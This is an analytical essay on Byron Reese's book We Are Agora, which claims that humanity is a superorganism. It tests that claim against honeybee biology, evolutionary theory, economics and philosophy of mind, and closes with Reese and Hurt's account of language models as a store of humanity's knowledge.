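# Byron Reese's We Are Agora: humanity as a superorganism, and what that means for AI

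## The book, its author and the idea of a superorganism

*We Are Agora* (2023) is a popular book about science and philosophy by Byron Reese, an American technology entrepreneur and futurist. Reese argues that humans together form a superorganism, a single living creature made of other living organisms, much as bees form a hive. He says people don't notice it because it exists on a scale far above their own. He names it Agora, after the marketplace where people gathered in ancient Greek cities.

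Reese has spent about 25 years founding and running internet and software companies. According to SpeakerNow's *Byron Reese*, a speakers' bureau biography, he started his first business as an undergraduate at Rice University, later founded and sold two companies, Hot Data and PageWise, and was chief innovation officer at the online publisher Demand Media. An older World Economic Forum profile lists him as running Gigaom, a technology research firm, and hosting a podcast called *Voices in AI*. His best-selling book is *The Fourth Age* (2018), which he describes as a philosophy book about AI.

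Reese came to the subject of superorganisms through beekeeping, which he discovered by accident. He says in Ross Dawson's podcast interview *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity* (2023) that he signed up for a merit badge in bookkeeping at a Boy Scout camp, but "bookkeeping" was a typo for "beekeeping". What he learned about hives eventually led him to ask whether people also come together to form another creature. In the book's introduction, long stretches of which appear in translation in Startupbusiness' *We Are Agora, Byron Reese explores the micro and macro of life*, he asks whether each person is literally a cell of a larger organism. He says that he began writing without knowing the answer and finished convinced that the creature exists.

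According to its publisher, BenBella Books, the book covers what life is and how it formed, the origin of multicellular life, the emergence of consciousness and how other superorganisms formed in nature, before Reese poses eight questions about Agora itself. BenBella's description lists three: whether Agora has a body as people do, whether it can explain war, which humans control and almost nobody wants, and how it accounts for long-term progress. The book may treat war more briefly than this list suggests, because Reese seems to have said in This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024) that his chapters on war and economic systems were dropped before publication. In the introduction, he describes the work as mostly science but partly metaphysics, because it deals with mind, consciousness and the self, which he thinks science cannot fully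 investigate.

### Superorganisms and emergence

Reese defines a superorganism broadly, and he asks readers to start with their own bodies. A person's cells are alive, and each lives its own life. The person is also alive, and is a different creature from any of the cells, yet the person and the cells are made of the same matter. Reese finds this very odd, and thinks people would find it absurd if they hadn't grown up with the idea. One could imagine a universe in which the cells lived but no person arose from them, and a human body was just a bag of cells, like an aquarium full of fish.

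The person differs from the aquarium because of emergence, the appearance in a whole of abilities or properties that none of its parts has. Reese's example is a clock, whose gears can tell the time when put together in the right way, though no single gear can. Similarly, people have a sense of humour, though none of their cells does. In his conversation with Dawson, he gave two marks of a superorganism: its parts have specialised so far that they can no longer live on their own, and their interactions produce new abilities. A human being meets that standard, and Reese suggested that a cockroach does too.

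Biologists generally use "superorganism" more narrowly. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler (1865–1937) introduced the word for colonies of social insects. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (2025) recounts that Wheeler saw a "striking analogy" between an ant colony and the colony of cells that makes up an animal. In this analogy, the queen corresponds to the egg, and the worker castes, with their different builds and jobs, correspond to the body's tissues. According to *Revising the Superorganism* (2019), Wheeler used the concept to argue that colonies are full biological individuals, both in their physiology and in their evolution, whereas biologists today mostly apply it to colonies that natural selection acts on as units. Reese's claim that a hive really is a creature is therefore closer to Wheeler's view than it might appear.

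He is further from the strictest modern definition, which is based on reproduction. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (2023) lists its conditions as queens that mate only during one period early in adult life and store the sperm permanently, young that develop into queens or workers before adulthood, and workers that never mate. Once a lineage has whole generations of workers that stay unmated for life, it has passed a point of no return. A worker can then have descendants of its own kind only through the colony, much as a skin cell can only through the body. Reese requires only dependence and new abilities. The difference matters a good deal for a theory about humans, who specialise by trade but have no caste of lifelong non-breeders.

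### The honeybee colony

A honeybee colony satisfies both definitions, so it is a good example of what the word involves. Some of Reese's facts about honeybees need correcting.

Honeybees in a colony divide their labour. In temperate climates, a worker spends its early weeks inside the nest, nursing the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae), and switches to foraging at three to four weeks of age, as *Somatic Maintenance Resources in the Honeybee Worker Fat Body* (2013) describes. Other bees guard the entrance against robbers from neighbouring hives. The queen lays eggs but, as Reese rightly points out, does not rule. The mainstream explanation of how the colony holds together is self-organisation, in which bees respond to what is near them and a complex order arises without any bee having a plan for it. *Revising the Superorganism* reviews this explanation and partly challenges it.

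That order also keeps the hive warm. Reese told Dawson that a hive is a warm-blooded animal that regulates its body temperature to 97 degrees Fahrenheit, although the bees in it are cold-blooded. His figure is nearly right for the brood nest, where the young develop, but it is the top of a range rather than a set point. *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat* (Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues, 2021) gives that range as 32–36 °C, or about 90–97 °F. Colonies without brood are generally cooler, and their temperature is much less steady. Workers warm the brood because it cannot produce enough heat to protect itself. *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation* (2010) reports that when pupae stay below 32 °C for too long, many emerge with shrivelled wings and legs or a malformed abdomen, and some adults have defects in their nerves and behaviour.

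Reese is wrong, though, to call honeybees "cold-blooded". Most insects can control their temperature only by moving somewhere warmer or cooler, but the Western honeybee generates heat in its own body, as *Dynamics of Collective Decision Making of Honeybees in Complex Temperature Fields* (2013) explains. Most workers and drones help heat the nest, but freshly emerged bees cannot yet do so. Individual bees can make heat, so Reese's contrast between a warm animal and its cold parts fails. The hive is still a good example of emergence because control of the temperature emerges at the level of the colony. The bees keep the area around the brood within a band of four degrees Celsius, which allows them to start rearing young in the middle of winter.

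His figure for the life of a hive is much further off. He told Dawson that a hive may live 50 or 100 years, and on This Anthro Life he said perhaps a century. The biologist Thomas Seeley found that established wild colonies in the trees of New York State's Arnot Forest lived five to six years on average, and that colonies in their first year did worse, according to *Geographical Distribution and Selection of European Honey Bees Resistant to Varroa destructor* (2020). Survival rates look even lower in Germany. *Population demography of feral honeybee colonies in central European forests* (2022) draws on 112 colonies in three woodland regions and reports survival rates of 90% in summer, 16% in winter and an estimated 72% in spring. Together, these rates imply that about one colony in ten lasts a full year. Observers around Munich recorded a winter survival rate of 21% between 2016 and 2023,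 according to *Monitoring Free‐Living Honeybee Colonies in Germany* (2025), although volunteers elsewhere reported 46%.

Reese may mean a line of daughter colonies, which might well last a century. But daughter colonies are offspring, so their years don't count toward the original colony's lifespan, just as a family's 300-year history doesn't count toward the age of one member.

Even on this smaller scale, a colony persists while its members come and go, as a body does while it replaces its cells. Reese puts the life of an ordinary bee at a few weeks, and workers that emerge in autumn live eight to ten months. A colony that lasts five or six years therefore lives about seven times as long as even those autumn workers. It also outlasts any one queen's reign, since the established colonies Seeley studied changed queens every summer.

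The change of queens is part of swarming, which is how a colony reproduces. *SIMplyBee* (2023) models swarming as one of the main events in a colony's life. The old queen flies off with some of the workers to found a new colony, while the other workers stay behind with the drones. New queens then emerge in the old nest and compete, and the winner goes out to mate.

Rival queens fight to the death in this competition, and after that the colony settles into the close cooperation that people admire, as *Contextual organismality* (2016) points out. Evolutionary biologists treat the control of such conflict as central to the idea of a superorganism. *Understanding tumor heterogeneity as functional compartments* (2011), which compares tumours with insect societies, counts a group as a higher-level organism once conflicts among its members have been resolved or sufficiently suppressed. Reese says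 less about this conflict in his interviews. He prefers to stress that the hive works because every bee does its small part, and that no genius bee carries the rest.

Reese also mentions the old custom of telling the bees when their keeper dies, and takes it as a hint that the hive needs, at some level, to understand. The custom is touching, but it is evidence only about beekeepers.

### Cells, people and Agora

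Reese arranges life in levels. The cell is the lowest level, and he calls it primary life because it is alive but contains nothing smaller that is alive. Cells form multicellular creatures such as bees and people. Bees form colonies, which gives them at least three levels. Humans seem to have only two, and Reese asks whether there is another level above them.

Reese illustrates the idea with a poster of a kitten. Up close, the dots of the picture turn out to be tiny photographs of kittens, and under a microscope, those photographs might turn out to consist of smaller ones. The poster might itself be a dot in a far larger picture, which nobody standing in front of the poster could see. Reese argues that, in the same way, a cell cannot perceive the person it belongs to, and a person could not expect to perceive Agora. He therefore looks for indirect signs of Agora by making predictions that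 should hold if it exists.

The poster shows clearly that the same material can carry two patterns at once, so it makes little sense to ask which one is "really" there. Reese reinforces this with a thought experiment on This Anthro Life. If a person were separated into single cells and each cell were kept alive in its own dish, every cell might live out its life, but the person would be gone, because the person was the arrangement of the cells. Neither example gives any reason to think that a further level exists above people. Someone designed the poster so that its photographs would form a kitten, whereas a heap of photographs forms nothing, and the dispute is about whether humanity is more like the poster or the heap.

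Reese sees no reason in principle for the levels to stop at Agora. Several Agoras might combine into something larger. But he thinks time limits the series. Lifespans grow with each step, from days for a cell to a century for a person and thousands of years for Agora, and eventually a creature would need to live longer than the universe has existed.

### Older versions of the idea

For centuries, thinkers have described human society as a single creature. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man whose body consists of its subjects. Adam Gamwell, the host of This Anthro Life, put the comparison to Reese. Hobbes's subjects create the state by agreement, whereas people formed Agora without ever agreeing to, just as cells formed Gamwell's body.

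The Gaia hypothesis, which the British scientist James Lovelock developed in the 1970s, holds that the Earth's living things and their surroundings act as a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. Reese cites the steady saltiness of the oceans and the level of oxygen in the air as examples, though geologists think that oxygen has varied considerably. He notes that Lovelock was never very specific about whether the Earth is alive or only functions as if it were. Reese also leaves that open and is willing to speak of what Gaia "wants", as one might say that a sports car wants a certain fuel, but he is much less relaxed about Agora.

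Other forerunners concern mind and technology. From the 1920s, the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea of the noosphere, a layer of human thought that surrounds the Earth as the layer of living things does. Writers on the "global brain" compare people to nerve cells and communication networks to the connections between those cells. The American writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "technium" for the whole interconnected system of human technology, which he thinks has tendencies of its own.

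Reese told Dawson that the noosphere is less biological and scientific than what he is attempting, and that Kelly puts technology at the centre. Dawson, whose book *Living Networks* treats humanity as a superorganism in the making, gives the internet a large part in the process. Reese replied that Dawson's standard was too high. The people of Ur, in ancient Mesopotamia, already specialised, exchanged ideas and did together what none could do alone, so they formed Agora. He dates its birth to the first cities, five or ten thousand years ago. They communicated more slowly than people on a modern network, but Reese considers that a difference of degree, like the one between a cockroach and a human.

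### Reception

The book has found its audience mainly through podcasts. Dawson's interview came out the day after publication, and he had not yet read the book. In March 2024 the science writer Michael Shermer discussed it with Reese for Skeptic's *How Humanity Functions as a Single Superorganism*. The listed topics ranged from why things die to whether AI will create a superorganism. Gamwell, who had read the book, called the hypothesis very compelling and said he leaned towards it. On The Innovation Show, Aidan McCullen asked what it might mean for running organisations. Startupbusiness praised the book's clear writing, and a reader with an advance copy from NetGalley, a site that supplies books to reviewers, found it "thoughtful, fascinating, and fun". No major newspaper or scholarly journal appears to have reviewed it.

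## Whether humanity is literally one living creature

Reese insists that he is asking whether humanity is one living creature "not in a metaphorical sense but literally", as Startupbusiness translates the book's introduction. In interviews, though, the strength of his claim varies. He calls Agora "a scientific fact" in *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity*. Three months later, on This Anthro Life, he called it a living, thinking creature that he believes in, though nobody can be sure it exists. Towards the end of that conversation he said that nobody has to accept even this, because Agora is also a useful metaphor for the division of labour and the scale of human societies.

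The claim that humanity is one living creature needs evidence if it is meant as a scientific fact, or as something between a metaphor and a scientific fact. As a metaphor, it only has to help people think. Reese argues in the introduction that people know many things they cannot prove scientifically, such as that their mothers love them. That is true, but most people who know their mothers love them have years of evidence for it.

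Reese calls his predictions about Agora falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be false. This is a sensible start, but a falsifiable prediction can still be weak evidence when it comes true. By Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies the odds that Agora exists by P(observation | Agora) / P(observation | no Agora). If trade, law and learning would produce the same observation even if Agora did not exist, that ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

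### Pencils and the invisible hand

Reese's favourite evidence is that humanity can do things no single person can. His main example comes from "I, Pencil", a 1958 essay in which Leonard Read points out that no one person knows how to make a pencil, because the job includes felling the tree, mining the graphite, making the metal band and mixing the paint. Reese concludes that Agora makes pencils. He says the same of smartphones, which by his count contain about 60 chemical elements, twice as many as a human body. He complains that people credit such things to Adam Smith's "invisible hand" without saying whose hand it is, and he thinks it is Agora's.

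Read drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote the essay to show that people who buy and sell freely can coordinate to make pencils without a mastermind. The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained how in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). If a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to something else. They can respond to the price without knowing about the mine. Likewise, the graphite miner works for wages and needs no interest in pencils. Smith's "hand" is a figure of speech for results that nobody intended, so it doesn't imply that anyone is directing the market.

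Reese could reply that the market is how Agora makes pencils, just as chemical signals are how a body heals a cut. Explaining how a heart pumps doesn't show that there is no animal. But we have other reasons to believe in the animal, while the pencil was supposed to be the reason to believe in Agora. When Dawson suggested the market as a mechanism of collective intelligence, Reese said he disagreed and moved on without explaining why. He should have explained, since the market is the main alternative to his theory.

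It is also hard to see how humanity could have failed this test. If new abilities are enough to make a group a creature, then a great many groups are creatures, including two people carrying a piano that neither could lift alone. Reese has a chapter on mammoth hunters, ten of whom could bring down an animal that would have defeated any one of them. He treats such a band as a forerunner of Agora.

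### Manhattan's food supply

On This Anthro Life, Reese uses Manhattan to illustrate Agora. Every day 10,000 tons of food arrive for 40,000 restaurants and grocery shops, and there are usually about the right number of bagels and pizza slices, although nobody decides the total. He compares this to the body, where 240 kinds of cell each follow their own rules and no platelet is in charge of clotting the blood. Humans similarly have 10,000 occupations, he says, such as the restaurant manager who orders flour.

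His tonnage is plausible. *Five Borough Food Flow*, a 2016 study for the New York City government, estimated that about 19 billion pounds of food enter the city each year, or some 26,000 tons a day. Manhattan has about a fifth of the city's residents, which would give it 5,000 tons a day, but commuters and visitors roughly double its population on a working day. The figure of 40,000 outlets seems to be for the whole city rather than Manhattan, because the study counted about 42,000 across all five boroughs.

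The other two numbers depend on how finely one divides cells and jobs into types. Textbooks have long given about 200 types of human cell, while newer surveys distinguish many more. Reese attributes his 10,000 occupations to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) gives the bureau's total as 5,412, and the federal classification groups American jobs into 867 detailed occupations. These differences do little to weaken the comparison, since thousands of specialised jobs clearly exist.

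The city gets about the right amount of flour through thousands of small corrections, which managers make to stay in business. A pizzeria that runs out on Friday orders more for the next Friday, one that throws dough away orders less, and the wholesaler adjusts in turn. Reese's other example, the city's taxis, has more central direction than he acknowledges, because Uber's software matches drivers with passengers and raises fares where cars are scarce. His comparison of a manager to a platelet is also odd, because a manager can close the restaurant and move to another state.

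Another difficulty is deciding where the creature begins and ends. Reese likes the example of Manhattan because an island has clear edges, but an island that imports nearly all its food looks more like an organ than an animal. He has also asked why New York City would not be a superorganism if an ant colony is one. If the city is one, a New Yorker belongs to both the city and Agora, and perhaps to the United States and a multinational company as well, whereas a liver cell belongs to only one liver in one body. Carmel notes that people can belong to several higher-level groups at once, and that some of these groups overlap without either containing the other.

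### Dependence on others

Reese makes a stronger case when he says that people can no longer live apart from society. He told Dawson that a bee moved 50 miles from its hive will not live out its life, and that a human on a desert island would not thrive without 5,000 years of accumulated culture. This claim can be tested, and it was false for most of human history. Reese himself describes hunter-gatherers as jacks of all trades, so any hundred of them would have shared about 90% of what they knew.

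Carmel compared human societies over the past 12,000 years with earlier transitions in which independent organisms became parts of a larger one, using three criteria: the size of the largest political unit, the number of occupations, and whether members could leave and survive on their own. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Early societies had perhaps two to four roles. The first Mesopotamian cities, between 5,800 and 5,100 years ago, had more than ten crafts, Egyptian texts from about 3,900 years ago mention more than 60, and the Roman Empire had several hundred. Carmel concludes that leaving for good became nearly impossible once cities appeared, which is also when Reese thinks Agora was born.

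This is Reese's best scientific support, but it supports a weaker claim. Carmel hypothesizes that human society is *undergoing* a transition to a new kind of individual, and thinks it is at an embryonic stage because states often collapse quickly. He also warns that each of his criteria could rise for reasons other than such a transition.

One such reason is farming. Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, describes a loop in which grain produces a storable surplus, the surplus feeds specialists, and a larger, more specialised population grows more grain, while people lose the ability to provide for themselves. Krall, an economist, calls the result an "economic superorganism", but she says the term is not biological and that no humans are superorganisms in the way some insects are.

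Depending on each other doesn't make organisms a single creature. Many fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them cannot reproduce without each other, but they are still separate organisms. Not everyone depends on the rest of humanity, either. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live with almost no outside contact. So either Agora doesn't include all of humanity, or part of it can live without the rest.

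### Conformity

A superorganism, according to Reese, requires its parts to behave alike and destroys those that don't. He expected this to count against Agora, because people are individuals and not "mindless worker bees". Then he noticed how much they conform. On This Anthro Life he points out that nobody wears half a moustache. An employee who came to work in a monocle and cape, or stopped using punctuation, would not be promoted. Schools teach and test the same things, armies shave recruits' heads, and a surgeon who ignores his training and operates in his own way may go to prison. Reese reckons there are a thousand matters in which people must conform for every one in which they are free.

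Experiments support his point, but they also show that people conform mainly to their own groups. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, cites a version of Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people hear others give wrong answers before giving their own. Psychology students went along with other psychology students 58% of the time, but with students of ancient history only 8% of the time. This pressure holds a group together partly by setting it apart from other groups, which is a problem for the idea that all of humanity is one creature.

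Much of Reese's list also has a simpler explanation. Bricklayers who have never met can build a wall together because they learned the same methods, which is useful to each of them, and punctuation helps readers. However, Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) found in a review of research that groups did better when members kept distinct identities and responsibilities, and worse when individuals blended into the group. Reese could accept this, because his theory requires people to be specialised as well as alike. But if both conformity and variety fit the theory, it is unclear what pattern of human behaviour would not fit it.

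### Learning and long life

Reese emphasizes the claim that a city learns. When students cut across a lawn, they wear a track that shows where the pavement should have gone, and a city is full of such records of what people want. He says that no planner could have designed Manhattan and that it had to grow. He may well be right, but a river also cuts a channel that records where water has flowed, and we don't say that the river learns. People learn from the track when they notice it and lay pavement there, but that doesn't show that the city itself learns.

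He explains moral progress in a similar way. People are born much as they were a thousand years ago, yet crowds no longer gather to watch cats burn, as they once did in France. Reese attributes the change to Agora growing up. But in the same answer he mentions two other causes that would be enough to explain it: technology relieved scarcity, and utopian writers from the 1650s onwards argued for universal education and legal equality, which later generations partly achieved.

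Agora should also live far longer than its members, for thousands of years by Reese's estimate. This is the weakest of his tests. Any group that replaces its members, such as a university or a herd of deer, can outlast them. And because nobody has seen a creature like Agora die, the estimate is only its supposed present age of five or ten thousand years.

### What biologists require

Biologists disagree about what makes a group an organism, but most require more than dependence and new abilities. According to *Revising the Superorganism*, Wheeler regarded insect colonies as individuals because they act as units, persist, develop and, above all, reproduce as colonies. Agora does not meet the reproduction criterion because it has no offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines an individual as a stable, physically separate thing whose interdependent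 parts work towards shared reproductive goals with little conflict. Humanity does have interdependent parts, as this definition requires.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober revived the word "superorganism" in 1989. They argued that a group becomes like an organism when its members stop competing to out-reproduce one another, so that natural selection acts between groups instead. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, turned the idea into mathematics. Their starting point is an equation for the expected change in the average genetic value *p* for some trait:

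E(Δp) = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Here *w* is expected reproductive success relative to the population's average, *i* stands for a group, and *j* stands for a member of that group. The first term is selection between groups, which is positive when groups with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is selection within groups, averaged over all groups.

Gardner and Grafen then asked when a group behaves as if natural selection had designed it to maximise its own success. They set out six mathematical links that would justify seeing a group this way. All six hold if the members are genetically identical, like the cells of a body. Four hold if members differ genetically but have equal reproductive prospects. If members differ in both respects, as people do, none holds. The second term is a problem for Reese, but humans' lack of a sterile worker caste is not, because such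 a caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to behave this way.

The first term is also a problem for Reese, because it is a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together across groups, and there is only one Agora. With a single group the term is zero, so natural selection between Agoras cannot have shaped anything. Cities and states have competed, and some have absorbed others, but that would make the cities and states creatures, rather than humanity as a whole.

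Reese has a story that might fill the gap, although it is about planets. In both interviews he supposes that the Earth's life acts as one system, as in the Gaia hypothesis, and asks what such a system would need to survive. He argues that it should have exactly one intelligent species, because a planet with none cannot stop an asteroid and a planet with many will probably blow itself up. Reese thinks that Agora exists to deflect the asteroid. In his account, rocks blasted off living planets then carry life to new ones, so planets with the right amount of intelligence leave descendants. He predicts that any life found elsewhere will use the same DNA as ours. This is his most clearly falsifiable prediction, but it concerns how life spreads through space, so neither result would show whether humans form a single animal.

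In 2009, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed a more inclusive standard, which judges organisms by cooperation and conflict. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* explains that a unit is more of an organism when its parts cooperate more and conflict less, however they inherit their traits. A group can therefore be an organism to some degree, and cultural ties can count. If Agora counts as an organism in biology, it is probably by this standard, and the degree depends on how much people fight.

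### Conflict between people

Honeybees also have conflicts of interest. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and each worker has a genetic interest in raising her own sons. But workers prevent one another from reproducing, which biologists call policing. Gardner and Grafen judge that policing represses competition in honeybee colonies almost completely. The conformity that matters most in a hive therefore concerns breeding rather than odd behaviour. Under policing, a worker's genes are passed on mainly through the queen's offspring, so what is good for the colony is usually good for those genes.

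Human societies restrict reproduction far less. People have their own children, and someone who cheats a neighbour may have more children as a result. Laws and punishments restrain cheating, but Gardner and Grafen's analysis implies that they are not signs of Agora at work, as Reese might take them to be. On their analysis, policing has to arise before a group can evolve as a unit, so it is a cause of superorganisms and cannot be one of their adaptations.

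The most sympathetic psychological account, Kesebir's *The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality* (2011), partly supports the comparison. It lists five features of superorganisms: communication that integrates the members, unity of action, little inherited variation within the group, a common fate, and ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour. Kesebir finds that people can show all five "partly and flexibly". Human groups lack the close kinship of hives, but shared culture makes their members alike. Guilt and shame discourage selfishness, while monogamy and food sharing reduce differences in how many children people raise. Kesebir presents the superorganism as a metaphor that organises findings about human psychology.

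She also finds that outside threats, especially war, bring out these features most strongly. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% during September 2001. If human groups become hive-like by uniting against other humans, each surge of unity within a nation can divide the species further. Only something like Reese's asteroid could threaten everyone at once.

When Dawson described humanity as divided against itself, Reese agreed that no beehive works with half its bees plotting against the other half. He still maintained that new abilities are enough to make a superorganism. But two armies at war both have such abilities, so by this standard conflict doesn't count against Agora at all. Reese's concession therefore has no effect on his theory, which leaves out the test that biologists care about most.

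Reese also compares people to the left and right hands of one body, neither of which can win if the other loses. This is good moral advice, but the comparison fails as biology. A left hand can have descendants only through the body it shares with the right, while the victors in a war can take the losers' land and raise their own children on it.

Reese could fairly answer that a body with cancer is still a body. But cancer is a breakdown in a body whose cells began with the same genes and a common interest, and people have never had such a common interest.

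### Whether Agora could be conscious

Reese's publisher describes Agora as conscious, with its own motivations and goals. That is a separate claim from saying that Agora is alive. An oak is alive but presumably feels nothing, and a group might conceivably have a mind without being an organism.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made the best-known case for taking group minds seriously in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is wholly physical. If it is true, a brain must be conscious because of how its matter is organised and what that matter does. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that act as intelligently as people but have strange bodies. One kind has a brain spread across detachable limbs that signal to one another, and another has millions of insects in place of nerve cells. He argues that it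 would be mere prejudice to deny that such beings are conscious because their parts are far apart or are themselves alive.

But the United States resembles these aliens. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and the country as a whole pursues goals, monitors its own condition and responds to attack. Schwitzgebel concludes that materialists who would accept that the aliens are conscious should probably accept that the country is too. He knows this sounds strange, and a reader may prefer to treat it as a reason to doubt materialism.

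The philosopher François Kammerer replied in the same year that a materialist can deny that the United States is conscious. He proposed, roughly, that a whole is not conscious if it acts like a conscious being only because conscious parts of it think about the whole. The United States goes to war because its citizens and officials think about the United States, whereas the insects in the alien's head never think about the alien. Oddly, this means that two countries could behave in exactly the same way and yet differ in consciousness because of what their citizens privately thought. Still, the proposal gives a principled reason to treat the United States and the alien differently.

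Kammerer's objection doesn't apply to Agora, because according to Reese people do not perceive Agora, and those who make pencils certainly do not have it in mind. But Schwitzgebel's argument itself is hard to apply to Agora, because it relies on the country acting as a unit. The United States has an army, a census and a foreign policy, while humanity as a whole has no government and rarely does anything together on purpose. Reese may not want the argument anyway, because it starts from materialism, and he told Dawson that he doesn't think people are machines.

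## What technology and language models are within Agora

Reese sees people as the living parts of Agora. He gives his fullest account of the non-living things they make, such as books, networks and machines, in an article on language models. These are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Reese and Hurt (2023) published the article on ChatGPT's first anniversary, twelve days before the book came out. Brett Hurt was then chief executive of data.world, a company that helps businesses organise their data. They treat language models as the latest step in a four-billion-year history of how life stores information.

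### From DNA to language models

Each step in this history removed one obstacle and ran into another.

| Step | When it began | What it made faster or cheaper | What was still hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | About 4 billion years ago | First store of information | Adding anything takes millennia |
| Brains | About 500 million years ago | Learning takes seconds, and there is far more room | Passing on what one has learned |
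| Speech | About 50,000 years ago | Knowledge passes between people at once | Speakers must be nearby, and memory is unreliable |
| Writing | About 5,000 years ago | Knowledge outlives the person who had it | Writing is expensive, so people save little |
| Printing | Almost 600 years ago | Copies become cheap | Finding anything in a library |
| Digital networks | 20th century | Searching takes a fraction of a second | Judging millions of results |
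| Language models | The 2020s | One answer replaces millions of pages | Making sure the answer is right |

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes writing in a similar way, as an external memory that saves each generation from solving the same problems again. It treats digital storage and AI-assisted decisions as the latest extension of that memory.

Some details in the article are wrong. Bacteria can pick up antibiotic resistance genes from one another within hours, so adding to DNA doesn't always take millennia. Reese and Hurt link the invention of the wheel to writing, but some of the oldest known wheels come from parts of Europe where nobody wrote. They also say knowledge first accumulated once people could write it down, but hunters had been improving their spears and traps long before that.

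Reese and Hurt insist that DNA is literally a data storage device, and its capacity is easy to work out. Each position in the human genome holds one of four letters, and it takes two bits to pick out one of four possibilities, because 2² = 4. A genome of about 3 billion letters therefore holds

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes,

or 750 megabytes. The exact count in *The complete sequence of a human genome* is 3,054,815,472 letters, which comes to 764 megabytes. Reese and Hurt put it at about 700 megabytes, which is close enough, and they point out that this would fit on a five-dollar flash drive.

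They illustrate the value of speech with a poisonous purple berry. Without speech, a species learns to avoid the berry only through natural selection. Individuals that like purple food eat the berry and die before reproducing, and after perhaps 10,000 years the survivors dislike purple. With speech, one person can tell another not to eat it. On This Anthro Life, Reese raised the figure to 100,000 years and called the warning a new mutation that the listener acquires in five seconds.

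A warning does spread faster than a mutation, but unlike an inherited aversion, it has to be taught to every generation. A false warning also spreads as easily as a true one. Many people in northern Europe long avoided tomatoes because they believed the fruit was poisonous. Reese and Hurt recognise this problem when they discuss the internet, where they think the difficulty is now judging whether information is accurate rather than finding it.

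### Agora's genome

Reese and Hurt use "genome" for all the information a creature can draw on. In this sense, a person's genome was once only DNA, then came to include the contents of the brain, and later any writing the person could get. Any two people have almost the same DNA but know very different things. Reese and Hurt conclude that Agora's genome is everything in people's brains, in books and on the internet. It includes the instructions for making a smartphone, which no one person knows in full.

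Language models, in their account, gather this knowledge into one source. Someone who asks a search engine about the difference between a cold and the flu gets millions of pages and has to sort the good from the bad. A language model gives one answer that draws on all of them. Reese told Gamwell that some 50 billion web pages would become one, and that humanity would flourish as never before once this really worked. The article more cautiously calls this a promise, "not yet the reality", because ChatGPT could confidently state falsehoods.

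"One source" is an exaggeration, since the article names several competing models. Much of what people know isn't in any of them. Reese and Hurt observe that the ancients wrote down what Plato knew but not his Aunt Martha's cure for lumbago, and a language model cannot recover her cure. In slides that the economist Brad DeLong reposted in *CROSSPOST*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that models give access only to traditions available online. Models serve people badly if those people have a small or unwritten language or secret knowledge.

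It is also unclear whether the internet is part of Agora. After describing future technology to Gamwell, Reese said that none of it is Agora, and that Agora is people, whom technology amplifies. He also agreed that a city's buildings are things people made, rather than Agora itself. But an animal's genome is inside the animal, and it does much more than amplify the cells. A body could not grow without it, whereas people built cities for thousands of years without the internet.

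Reese could answer that a part of a creature doesn't have to be alive. DNA isn't alive, as he and Hurt point out, but it is part of the body, and web pages might be part of Agora in the same way. Agora would then consist of people and some of their technology, which is not what he told Gamwell.

"Memory" would suit Reese's theory better than "genome". Nearly every cell in a body carries the whole genome, but each person knows only a small fraction of what humanity knows. Parents also pass a genome on to their offspring, and Agora has no offspring. In *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity*, Reese himself called the knowledge gathered in language models "a collective memory of this planet". People can keep some of their memories in a diary without it becoming part of their bodies. Similarly, Agora could keep much of its memory on the internet and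 still consist only of people.

### Recording everyday life

Reese thinks the next obstacle is death. People make thousands of small decisions a day and write down very little of what they learn from them, so most of that knowledge is lost when they die. He predicted on This Anthro Life that sensors will soon capture it. His example is a skillet that warns its owner of botulism in the food. Buyers would gladly pay an extra dollar for one, and it would collect data while protecting them.

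Reese expects that once sensors log everyone's actions and the results, people will draw on the experience of all those who lived before them. Everyone would then be wiser than anyone who has ever lived. People would still make their own choices. Reese compares them to someone with a metal detector on a beach, who can dig anywhere but will want to dig where it beeps.

A log of actions and results doesn't show what caused what, though. In such a log, people who take cough medicine would cough more than people who don't, because people take it when they are ill. To learn whether the medicine works, you have to know what would have happened without it, and that usually takes an experiment. Sensors would make experiments cheaper, so Reese may be partly right. He is less convincing when he says that to object is to argue for ignorance, because a person may want the knowledge and still not want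 an insurer to have a record of every dinner.

### Other accounts of people and their machines

Dawson thinks the internet is helping to turn humanity into a superorganism, and he expects brain-computer interfaces to take the process further. He values language models because they give people access, in distilled form, to anyone who has ever written anything, and he wants to know how groups could think better with them. When Reese compared this to Kelly's technium, Dawson answered that his own approach centres on humans.

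Reese thinks ancient Ur was already Agora. If people formed a superorganism before they had modern technology, language models can make it quicker or better informed, but they cannot create it.

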